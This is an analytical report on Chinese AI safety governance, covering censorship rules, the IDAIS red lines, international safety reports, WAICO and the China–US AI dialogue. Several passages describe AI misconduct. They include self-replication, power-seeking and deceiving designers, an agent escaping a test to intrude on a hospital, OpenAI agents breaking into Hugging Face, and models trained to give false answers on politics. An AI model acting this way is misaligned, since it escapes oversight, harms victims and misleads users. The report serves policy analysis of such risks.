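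### Which complaints the state tolerates

Fraud, job losses and harm to children are the safest subjects to raise, because officials already regard them as problems and critics can usually blame a company. The state has gone quite far to protect children, for example by banning AI partners for minors. Surveillance, censorship and the party's authority are dangerous subjects. The risk also depends on the form of criticism, and on several subjects the state has accepted one form and punished or censored another.

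| Subject | Tolerated | Punished or censored |
|---|---|---|
| Work | A magazine report on delivery algorithms; a worker's claim for unfair dismissal | Independent strikes by riders |
| Facial recognition and monitoring | A lawsuit against a safari park | Lao's post on monitoring during the pandemic |
| Digital ID | Comments sent to the ministry; *Caixin*'s report on scholars' doubts | Posts that called control of speech the real purpose |
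| AI and the economy | Worries about lost jobs | Articles on China as an "AI island" |

The limits on criticism are unpredictable, which probably makes people more cautious than a clear rule would. A journalist can guess that a report on AI scams will be acceptable, but a report on scams that the police ignored might not be. Criticising a company can become riskier once it matters to national plans. A magazine that investigated DeepSeek today the way *Renwu* investigated Meituan would be criticising a company that the government is proud of.

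### What official AI safety leaves out

Censorship is part of what the Chinese state means by AI safety. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could incite people to subvert the state or damage the national image. In practice, developers have to keep forbidden material out of the training data and filter the model's output (Wang, 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*).

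A standard in force since 1 November 2025 requires developers to guard against 31 risks, the first of which is violating core socialist values. Developers must also maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies had helped to write. They expect a model to treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the AIIA safety pledge contributed to the standard.

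The group also prompted three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The answers from Z.AI's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work instead. The answer from Alibaba's Qwen included some, but added state-sponsored ones and a reference to national unity. These controls can persist in products built on the models. A Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government, according to research that Wang cites.

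China Media Project uses such findings to argue against foreign researchers who see Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety converging. Its warning is fair but does not refute them, because a government can fear both free speech and models that escape control, and the same standard covers some risks that foreign developers also test for.

The more serious problem is that the official meaning counts a chatbot's criticism of the party as a danger but leaves out the harm that censorship does to the chatbot's users. It also leaves out the risk that the police will use AI to find and silence critics, which was essentially Lao's concern. Wang notes that China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance mentions privacy but omits freedom of expression and access to information. Human rights groups elsewhere would count all the omitted harms among the main risks of AI.

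This omission also affects technical safety research. Concordia AI treats a model's dishonesty as an early sign that people might lose control of it. When China Media Project asked Z.AI's model about democratisation in Taiwan, it answered that no such process existed. A developer that trains a model to give that answer is following the state's safety rules but making the model less truthful. Chinese researchers can publish freely on models that deceive their testers, but would take a considerable risk by studying models that mislead users because the law requires it.

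## Chinese scientists in international safety work

Within AI safety, Chinese scientists have been freest to work with foreigners on extreme risks. Discussing models that deceive their testers, for example, does not require them to criticise any Chinese policy, and many foreign scientists share their concern. Since 2023, Chinese and foreign scientists have signed joint statements and contributed to the same scientific reports. Much of this work is Track 2 dialogue, in which experts discuss government business without formally representing their governments.

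Norms can spread through such contacts without a treaty or any government having to make a concession to another. Scientists from several countries first agree on some wording. The Chinese participants then restate it at home in terms officials already use, and an institute or standards committee puts it into its own document. Singer and colleagues see the founding of CnAISDA as an example, and think ideas that spread this way may prove more resilient than international frameworks that have to reconcile conflicting priorities.

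In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published one of the first joint statements, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Zeng Yi and other Chinese academics and industry leaders signed it. Singer and colleagues believe that including prominent Chinese figures in such statements helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. But the statement proposed no remedy, so signing it did not commit anyone to supporting particular rules.

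### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have gone further by calling for specific measures in their statements. Four scientists convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua.

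The organiser is the Safe AI Forum. It started in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, a safety research group, and had become an independent non-profit by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Its known funders are all foreign:

- Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513. The funder has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.
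- The investor Jaan Tallinn gave $580,000 to the forum and $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
- The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

These grants total about $2.7 million. Few independent safety groups in China could raise that much. But a foreign non-profit generally needs an approved Chinese partner to hold an event in China, and state-backed institutions co-hosted both meetings there.

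| Meeting | Co-host or partner | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None named | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | BAAI | Red lines, registration of advanced models, international audits |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
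| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Proof of safety from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | AIGI at Oxford | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, with legal duties to test models and delay releases |

Participants discuss technical and policy questions for a day or more, turn the discussion into a statement and sign it. They often then present it to more powerful people. In Beijing they met senior officials and chief executives on the second day, and in Venice they met policymakers including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. The organisers' summary, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, does not mention who writes the first draft or how the group settles objections, so a reader can't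 tell whether a subject missing from a statement was controversial or never came up.

The statements have moved closer to what governments already fear. The Shanghai text was about AI systems that deceive their makers and might escape control. The London text is mainly about criminals and terrorists using AI, which threatens both the United States and China. According to the version Tsinghua AIR published, the two countries have a particular responsibility to coordinate. The London text also calls on governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger tests and a delayed release, and to put these into a "legal compact" because voluntary promises are not enough. It mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the dangers to prepare for next.

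### Five red lines

The Beijing meeting produced the most specific list of things that AI should never do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five:

- **Replication or improvement.** No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. An agent that rented a server and installed itself there unasked would cross this line. So would one that built a new system at least as capable as itself.
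- **Power-seeking.** No system should "unduly" increase its power and influence, for example by giving itself control of accounts it does not need.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. A model that hid its knowledge of pathogens during tests would be an example.

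Several of the terms are vague. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by themselves in July 2026, but whether they crossed the fourth line depends on how much harm counts as serious. The first line does not specify how much human "assistance" is enough when a company uses one model to help build the next.

Under the enforcement plan, governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross a line, and countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

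### Where the line on self-replication went

The line on replication is the easiest to trace because the idea is specific. Six months after the Beijing meeting, TC260 named self-copying as a possible danger in its first risk framework. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory included it among the seven areas in which they tested models. TC260's 2026 version addresses the other part of the line, self-improvement, by warning about a "self-accelerating" trend.

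Foreign organisations took up the idea too. In March 2025, the World Economic Forum (2025) listed unauthorised self-replication first among its examples of red lines and noted that the Beijing statement had explored a similar concept. That September, a group of scientists and politicians launched a global call for an international agreement on red lines. Zeng's endorsement appears on the campaign's website, AI Red Lines. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, the call suggests a ban on autonomous replication as one possibility and asks governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. They had not reached one as of early December.

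The World Economic Forum's acknowledgement is direct evidence that the Beijing statement had some influence abroad. The evidence from TC260 is weaker, because its drafters could have found the idea in Western writing.

A different passage of the Beijing statement provides the best textual evidence inside China. The scientists wanted governments to know about the most advanced AI within their borders and to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Eleven months later, CnAISDA's Paris initiative called for the international community to stay informed about the most advanced systems and be able to curb dangerous models. Its English version uses the word "proliferation", but the Chinese original, which Singer and colleagues reprint, translates literally as "the means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models". The two sentences make the same two points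 in the same order and in nearly the same words. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since Xue Lan and Yao had both signed the Beijing statement and their institutes hosted the Paris event.

The Beijing scientists proposed compulsory registration, which would have given governments these levers, but CnAISDA's Paris initiative does not mention it. The scientists also called for a ban on AI replication, with loss of market access as the penalty. TC260 instead lists replication as a risk, and Concordia AI treats it as something to test for. No Chinese rule is known to forbid a developer from building a model that can copy itself.

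### Who can change a scientific report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a common scientific account of AI risk. Governments asked for it at Bletchley, and Bengio chairs it. For the 2025 edition, Zeng sat on the advisory panel, Zhang Yaqin was a senior adviser and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. Calling this "China's role" can mislead, because the three positions carry very different powers. The table covers the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

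| Role in 2026 | Chinese participants | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advisory panel | A government nominee | Technical comments on the full draft |
| Senior advisers | Yao and Zhang, among 24 | Comments on the full draft |
| Writers | Ng, among more than 30 | Draft passages and help decide which comments to accept |

If the Chinese nominee thought that the chapter on open-weight models exaggerated their dangers, the nominee could send evidence, but the writers could leave the chapter unchanged. Yao could do the same and would probably get a careful hearing because of his reputation, but he had no veto either. Ng could propose a new paragraph and argue for it among the writers. Ng, who came from a private organisation in Beijing and not from the government, therefore had the most direct influence of the three on the wording. However, Ng was the only writer with a Chinese affiliation,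 and Bengio had final responsibility.

These rules protect the report from governments, but they also mean that a government's participation does not show that it agrees with the result. The report makes no policy recommendations, so China cannot be said to have accepted any. The United States is not among the nominating countries that Bengio and colleagues name, although researchers at American universities wrote much of the text. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI but no Chinese developer, which is a gap in a report that discusses open-weight models at length.

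The report reached Chinese readers. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) introduced it for a research centre at Fudan University, and the state newspaper China Daily interviewed one of the report's lead writers. This coverage makes the findings easier for Chinese officials to cite, but no official is known to have changed a rule because of them.

The Singapore Consensus, which builds on Bengio's report, has a narrower purpose. *Strengthening global AI safety*, by officials of Singapore's media and technology authority, reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed in 2025 on which technical problems in AI safety most need research. A list of research problems is easier to agree on than a red line because it doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything. Yao, Xue and Brian Tse are on the Consensus's steering committee for 2026, which probably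 gives them more say over its subjects than an ordinary contributor has.

### The World Internet Conference proposal

Chinese experts have also used a domestic forum to address an international audience. The World Internet Conference, organised by the CAC, is China's most prominent meeting on internet governance. In November 2025 its expert committee on AI published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a plan for governing frontier risks through the United Nations. Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. The listed contributors include people from Lenovo, the Cyber Security Association of China and a Moscow university that trains diplomats.

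The plan starts from the fair complaint that only a small group of countries take part in cross-border tests of frontier models. It proposes that countries share testing tools, warn each other of dangers, and jointly restrict the use of AI in work on missiles and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If someone identified a catastrophic risk, an emergency procedure could suspend dangerous experiments and halt the use of a model, according to Concordia AI.

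Suppose testers in Brazil found that a widely used Chinese or American model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. At present, they could tell the developer and publish a warning. Under the plan, they could raise an international alarm, and other countries could check the result with the same tools. Getting the model withdrawn would be harder, because somebody would have to order a company in Hangzhou or San Francisco to withdraw it, and neither China nor the United States has agreed to let a UN body give such an order.

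Concordia AI thinks the report could influence the CAC because the regulator has close ties to the conference. Chinese authorities had clearly also influenced the report. The CAC's standards committee had added missiles to its own list of dangers two months earlier, and the Politburo had asked for risk warning and emergency response in April. Concordia AI also noted that official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and never mentioned AI safety.

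The UN would be a difficult place to pursue the plan because many of the governments that would have to approve an emergency procedure have other priorities. In July 2026 all UN members met for the first time specifically to discuss AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the meeting. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most types of contributors ranked safety first, but governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack AI skills and equipment.

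### Joint testing and its obstacles

Scientists have found it much easier to write together than to test models together. The clearest exception is Singapore, which has worked with BAAI on red-teaming. Joint testing is valuable because each side sees how the other attacks a model, and a trick that fails in English may succeed in Chinese. It also requires more trust than a joint statement, because attackers can use the same methods that testers use to get dangerous biological advice out of a model.

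This is one reason American policymakers are sceptical. Singer and colleagues report that policymakers worry about accidentally improving China's dual-use capabilities, and that by mid-2025 members of Congress had proposed limits on AI research collaboration with China. BAAI, which co-hosted the Beijing dialogue and had worked with Singapore, is on the US Entity List, and this is already a practical obstacle. The listing does not forbid conversation, but a university lawyer may well advise researchers against it.

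China's own data laws require a security review before an organisation sends "important data" abroad, a category that could include records of tests on critical infrastructure. The authorities have also reportedly discouraged some AI researchers and executives from visiting the United States. Yao and Zhang, who are among the best-known scientists, still travelled to London in April 2026, but the young engineers who run the tests may find it harder to get permission.

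China is excluded from the international network of safety institutes, the most obvious place for joint tests. But the network has had its own troubles. The United States had promised $11 million for the network's work, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration has largely dismantled. Informal contact with China also continues. Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations, and the head of Singapore's institute, Kwok-Yan Lam, signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice.

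American and Chinese biosecurity experts have had some success by limiting themselves to a common threat, which did not require either side to open its laboratories or models to the other. Specialists from the two countries met in Beijing in November 2025 for a Track 2 dialogue, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The resulting *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* (2026), which NTI signed with CACDA, a Chinese arms control association, calls on countries to prevent terrorists and other non-state actors from misusing biology and to join international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those that AI creates.

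### Do safety ideas need a treaty?

Singer and colleagues advise foreigners to focus less on formal agreements and more on helping each country adopt safety ideas for its own reasons. They have good evidence that ideas can spread this way. AIIA turned the Seoul commitments into a Chinese pledge that far more Chinese companies signed than signed the original, and TC260 took up self-replication without any treaty. Singer also helped write the 2026 report, so this is partly a participant's view of the process.

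The same cases show that a country tends to leave out the commitments that would burden it most. AIIA dropped the promise to stop work on a model that a company cannot make safe, and CnAISDA dropped registration. No country is known to have adopted the demand for a third of research budgets, not even the Western countries whose scientists signed it. If "its own reasons" covers every reason a government might have, the theory is hard to test because it can explain any outcome after the fact.

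It works best for measures that help a country even if nobody else takes them. China benefits from protecting its hospitals against AI-enabled cyberattacks whatever the United States does. A long delay in releasing a powerful model is different, because customers can go to a foreign competitor that does not wait. Z.AI did delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 without a treaty, but only for months. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a mixed case, since it makes attacks harder at home but a terrorist can still order from a country that does not screen.

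The scientists don't seem to believe that spreading ideas will be enough. In Beijing they asked for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, and in London they asked for a legal compact on testing and delays. At their meetings, they can draft the wording of such an agreement and each side can learn what the other might accept, but only governments can conclude it.

### Whether the meetings reach anyone new

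Critics could fairly say that IDAIS invites people who already worry about extreme risks and then presents their agreement as newsworthy. The same people often reappear. Yao signed all five statements, advised Bengio's report and helps steer the Singapore Consensus. Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, has signed its statements and also contributed in Singapore, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Fynn Heide* (2025). Five statements from overlapping groups are weaker evidence of a scientific consensus than five from separate groups, and they do not show what most Chinese AI researchers think.

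The organisers can reply that the circle of participants has widened. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.AI), and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, both signed the Beijing red lines. Two months later Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit. The Beijing meeting may have encouraged Zhipu to sign, or Zhang may have attended because the company was already interested. ByteDance did not sign in Seoul, so a senior employee's signature on the red lines was not enough to commit the company.

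Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, and his colleague Hu Naying signed the Shanghai statement on deception and loss of control in July 2025. Four months later CAICT published the report that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. The two positions do not strictly conflict, since a person can want research on a danger that is still unlikely. But the statement evidently did not settle how much priority loss of control should get, even within the signatories' own institute. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to its model tests, and the signatories may have helped bring about that change.

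IDAIS also cites its meetings with officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the March 2024 meeting, says senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. It does not name the officials, and a host can easily express enthusiasm. The Shanghai participants also met senior officials.

The strongest evidence that the scientists' message has reached people outside their circle is Xi Jinping's reference to loss of control in a July 2026 speech, though he may not have meant what the scientists mean. The day before the speech, according to commentary in DigiChina, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay that seems to count preserving people's own judgement and power as part of human control. A government with that concern might restrict chatbots that make students dependent on them but do nothing about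 a model that copies itself.

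## WAICO and the China–US talks: where states take over

Governments took over much of the international discussion of AI risk in 2026. In May, China and the United States agreed to open an official dialogue, and in July China founded WAICO, an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Independent scientists and safety groups have no known seat in either. They can supply ideas, test results and introductions, but officials set the agenda and decide whom to invite.

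### From principles to an organisation

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China announced in October 2023. Two years later, China (2025) submitted the Initiative's text again as its contribution to a UN commission's work on AI. The Initiative warns of risks that are hard to predict and asks countries to give development and *anquan* equal weight.

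Sheehan traces some of the Initiative's language to ethics and governance principles that MOST's expert committees had published earlier. This is one of the clearer cases of experts influencing Chinese diplomacy, but the ministry had appointed those experts.

The principles had no organisation behind them until Premier Li Qiang proposed one at WAIC in July 2025. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country formally announced over the following year that it would join. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".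 *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the regional communications body RCC, also lists wider access to AI technology and services as an objective.

WAICO's founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. No major Western democracy signed. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed later, on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a private conversation with a Chinese official about plans for a much larger membership, mostly from the Global South.

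The ministry's summary of the agreement does not specify what organs WAICO will have, how members will vote, or whether scientists, companies and civil groups can take part. An intergovernmental organisation can include such groups. In the International Labour Organization, for example, employers' and workers' delegates vote alongside governments. If WAICO had a scientific panel that accepted outside evidence, Concordia AI could send the panel test results directly. If it had only a council of ministers, Concordia AI would first have to persuade a member government, most likely its own.

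At the launch of WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). He also called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. Giving every nation a seat is a reasonable demand on behalf of poorer countries, but that seat normally goes to the nation's government.

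China's purpose for WAICO is easier to guess than the organization's rules. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), written two months before the signing, predicts that Beijing will use WAICO to reach a preliminary consensus among friendly countries and then coordinate their positions at the UN. China has already done something similar through a group of countries working on AI capacity-building, which it chairs with Zambia. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution from that group.

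Graylin also thinks that China intends WAICO to compete with the UN's work on AI, but finds that the two programmes have much in common. WAICO's plans for training and for access to computing power and data closely match a fund that Guterres has proposed. Graylin therefore recommends that Western governments seek observer status at WAICO and take part in technical work on evaluation standards. This would also help scientists, because delegations need people who understand model tests.

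### Xi's speech and the meaning of control

Xi Jinping opened WAIC the day after the signing, giving his first keynote at the conference. Kristy Loke, writing in Graylin and colleagues, summarises his proposals in four points: openness and shared benefits, awareness of risk and controllable AI, cultural diversity, and global governance by consensus. She considers openness the speech's central theme. Xi offered people from developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years. He also offered cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

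Xi also spoke about loss of control, which Andrew Yao and others had raised for years. According to Loke, Xi divided the risks into those internal and those external to AI systems, which roughly matches the Western distinction between loss of control and misuse. A leading safety researcher told Paul Triolo that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

Chatham House interprets the same passages differently, arguing that human control in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the CAC. The two interpretations are compatible, since a safety researcher and a censor both want a model that obeys its operator, even if they disagree about who should give the orders and what the orders may be. A WAICO member that borrowed a Chinese standard for controllable AI might therefore get a requirement for a working off-switch, a test for forbidden political content, or both.

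### Whether WAICO displaces CnAISDA

CnAISDA has lost some attention to WAICO but has probably kept its main audience. It was meant to deal with foreign safety institutes such as those of Britain and the United States, and neither country has joined WAICO. Developing countries that want training or cheap computing power never had much reason to approach CnAISDA.

Its closer competitor is Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which the government introduced at WAIC in 2025. The centre publishes news of countries joining WAICO. At the 2026 conference it also issued a report on developments in global AI governance since China's 2025 action plan (Yao et al. (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*). These activities do not prove that the centre has an official role in WAICO, but they are the kind of work a secretariat would need.

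Official talks with Washington may reduce CnAISDA's importance more than WAICO does. A semi-official network was useful to foreigners while the two governments were not discussing AI risks. Once American officials can meet the CAC or the NDRC, they need such a network less.

### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

The first official China–US dialogue on AI took place in May 2024. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, the dialogue led to an agreement later that year that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

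Donald Trump and Xi agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. The Chinese announcement gave no details of its scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists, and could start within four to eight weeks.

They took longer. In September, the two sides' negotiators discussed AI during consultations on trade, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. When Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced the dialogue again and added a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which differ in small ways:

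| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue's American title does not limit it to machines that surpass humans. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. Both texts refer to the November meeting as the "next exchange", so the governments probably counted the September discussions as the first.

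China's foreign ministry called the dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)). On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026)). Her answer may mean that another agency was in charge, though spokespeople also use such answers to avoid a question.

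On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods for testing models and a direct way to send alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The two governments are not known to have held a separate session of the dialogue by early December, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention one.

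The leaders' own discussion of AI produced rather vague results. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that both sides wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". Bessent reported a more specific agreement on military AI, in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one description, he said humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, he said no "major military operation" would start without a human. The second version is much weaker, because an officer could approve an operation and then leave AI to choose all the targets. Xinhua quotes Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning the military.

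### What the incident channel would need

The channel is the most practical result so far. Suppose an AI agent being tested at a company in Hangzhou escapes and begins copying files from an American hospital. The hospital's defenders would see an intrusion from China and might assume the state was behind it. A quick message from Beijing could prevent retaliation and help the hospital shut the agent out.

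For the alert channel to work, the two governments have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report, who will be available to receive a warning at any hour, and what the recipient does next. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements did not settle who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

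Outside testers could be the first to notice a problem, particularly with open-weight models. But the published terms give them no way to use the channel. A university laboratory or Concordia AI would have to tell the developer or a Chinese agency and hope they passed the warning on. An agency might hesitate to report a leading Chinese company's failure to Washington, so a route for independent testers would make the channel more useful.

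### A slowdown that neither government has offered

In the weeks before the September summit, prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter regulation of AI. In October, American researchers asked Concordia's visiting delegation about a mutual slowdown. Beijing's published terms for the dialogue provide for an exchange of views and an incident channel, but include neither stricter regulation nor a slowdown.

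China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, described Beijing's preferred approach before the May summit. He said the two countries should have a "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off". The brake metaphor allows for tests before a release, but it also implies that the release will go ahead.

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI talks with China under President Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing is more afraid of falling further behind the United States than of terrorists with dangerous models. McGuire estimated in May that China was eight months behind. If both countries slowed down equally, China might have to accept that gap for as long as the agreement lasted. This reasoning is plausible, although a country that is behind could also gain from a slowdown that mainly constrained the leader.

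Washington would be no easier to persuade. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed strong regulations meant to "control and suppress" AI and would not allow them. Scientists who want a slowdown therefore have to convince both governments, but the official dialogue does not include them.

### Whom foreigners should talk to

Sheehan wrote a guide to possible Chinese counterparts shortly after the May summit. He based it partly on what contacts in China told him and warns that some of it is informed speculation.

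| Subject | Best Chinese counterpart | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests and standards for frontier models | CAC, with TC260 and CNCERT | Little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| AI policy as a whole | NDRC | Its coordinating role is unannounced, and its effectiveness unclear |
| Scientific progress and long-term effects | MOST | Mostly indirect influence on regulation |
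| Industrial uses and standards | MIIT | Supports the CAC's binding rules but does not lead on them |
| International governance | Foreign ministry and the party's foreign affairs commission | Other agencies write the domestic rules |

Sheehan thought the NDRC was a logical choice to lead the Chinese delegation, partly because of its ties to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already negotiates with Bessent on economic issues. If the foreign ministry led instead, he expected it to use its arms control department, which coordinates the ministry's work on AI. The ministry's North America department had led the 2024 delegation.

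The people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power in the Chinese system, and powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to talk to foreigners. This is a particular problem for unofficial meetings. A Tsinghua professor may speak excellent English and know every American in the room, but a CAC official who has never attended such a meeting may decide what Chinese companies must test.

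TC260's AI safety working group, WG9, could help connect the two. Sheehan expects it to become important to how the party and state deal with frontier risks, and its members already include Concordia AI. If the official dialogue set up a group on testing under the CAC, WG9's members would be obvious people to consult, so Concordia could contribute without a seat in the delegation.

### Unofficial visits and the ideas they carried

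Three American researchers travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in late April 2026, about two weeks before Trump's visit to China, to discuss loss of control over AI (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026, *Ahead of Beijing*). Steven Kelly had worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council, Mark Beall had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre, and Karson Elmgren is a China specialist at the think tank IAPS.

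Beall used Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how several layers of monitoring, including other AI systems, could help people supervise models too complex to check by hand. Kelly presented a method from intelligence work, in which analysts decide in advance which signs would precede a crisis and then watch for them. For loss of control, such a sign might be a model that repeatedly hides its actions from its testers.

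They spoke at two forums and met researchers, officials and industry representatives in private. They concluded there was a basis for structured dialogue but did not identify a Chinese official who changed position. Their visit can't easily explain the May agreement, because AI was already due to be on the summit agenda and a US senator was preparing to lead a delegation to the same two cities.

Around the time of the summit, Chinese experts published their own proposals, which Concordia AI collected. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested narrow measures instead, including exchanges on how to evaluate models and "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". Xiao warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, also proposed incident reporting and early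 warning.

Four months later, the two governments agreed on an incident channel, and in November Bessent promised exchanges on testing methods. Of all the unofficial proposals, these two are the most likely to have reached the official talks. But no official has credited Xiao or Cai, and the ideas were not unique to them. Washington and Moscow had agreed on a crisis hotline in 1963. In November 2025, Chinese and foreign experts proposed international warnings about AI dangers, and Sheehan, an American, also favoured talks on testing methods. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 then gave both governments a practical reason to want a channel.

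Other proposals have not appeared in the official results. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted to extend the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed procedures for assessing risks. The Shenzhen discussion of military AI instead moved from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general.

Participants in a WAIC session on cooperation suggested that countries could keep their own laws but share a vocabulary for incidents, a standard report form and thresholds for urgency, according to Graylin. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which reduced the danger of collisions between the American and Soviet navies. The incident channel still needs these details. If the governments adopted the session's categories or thresholds, that would be much better evidence of influence than another call for "communication". Experts were still suggesting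 practical steps at a Brookings event in October (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

### Objections to engagement, and the replies

Foreigners may learn little from Chinese experts who cannot depart far from official positions. Xiao and Sun work at a public university, and Cai works at a centre that the government launched. Cai's statement that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States could have come from a diplomat. An expert who told Americans that the use of AI by Chinese police was the greater danger would take a serious risk, given how the authorities treat critics at home.

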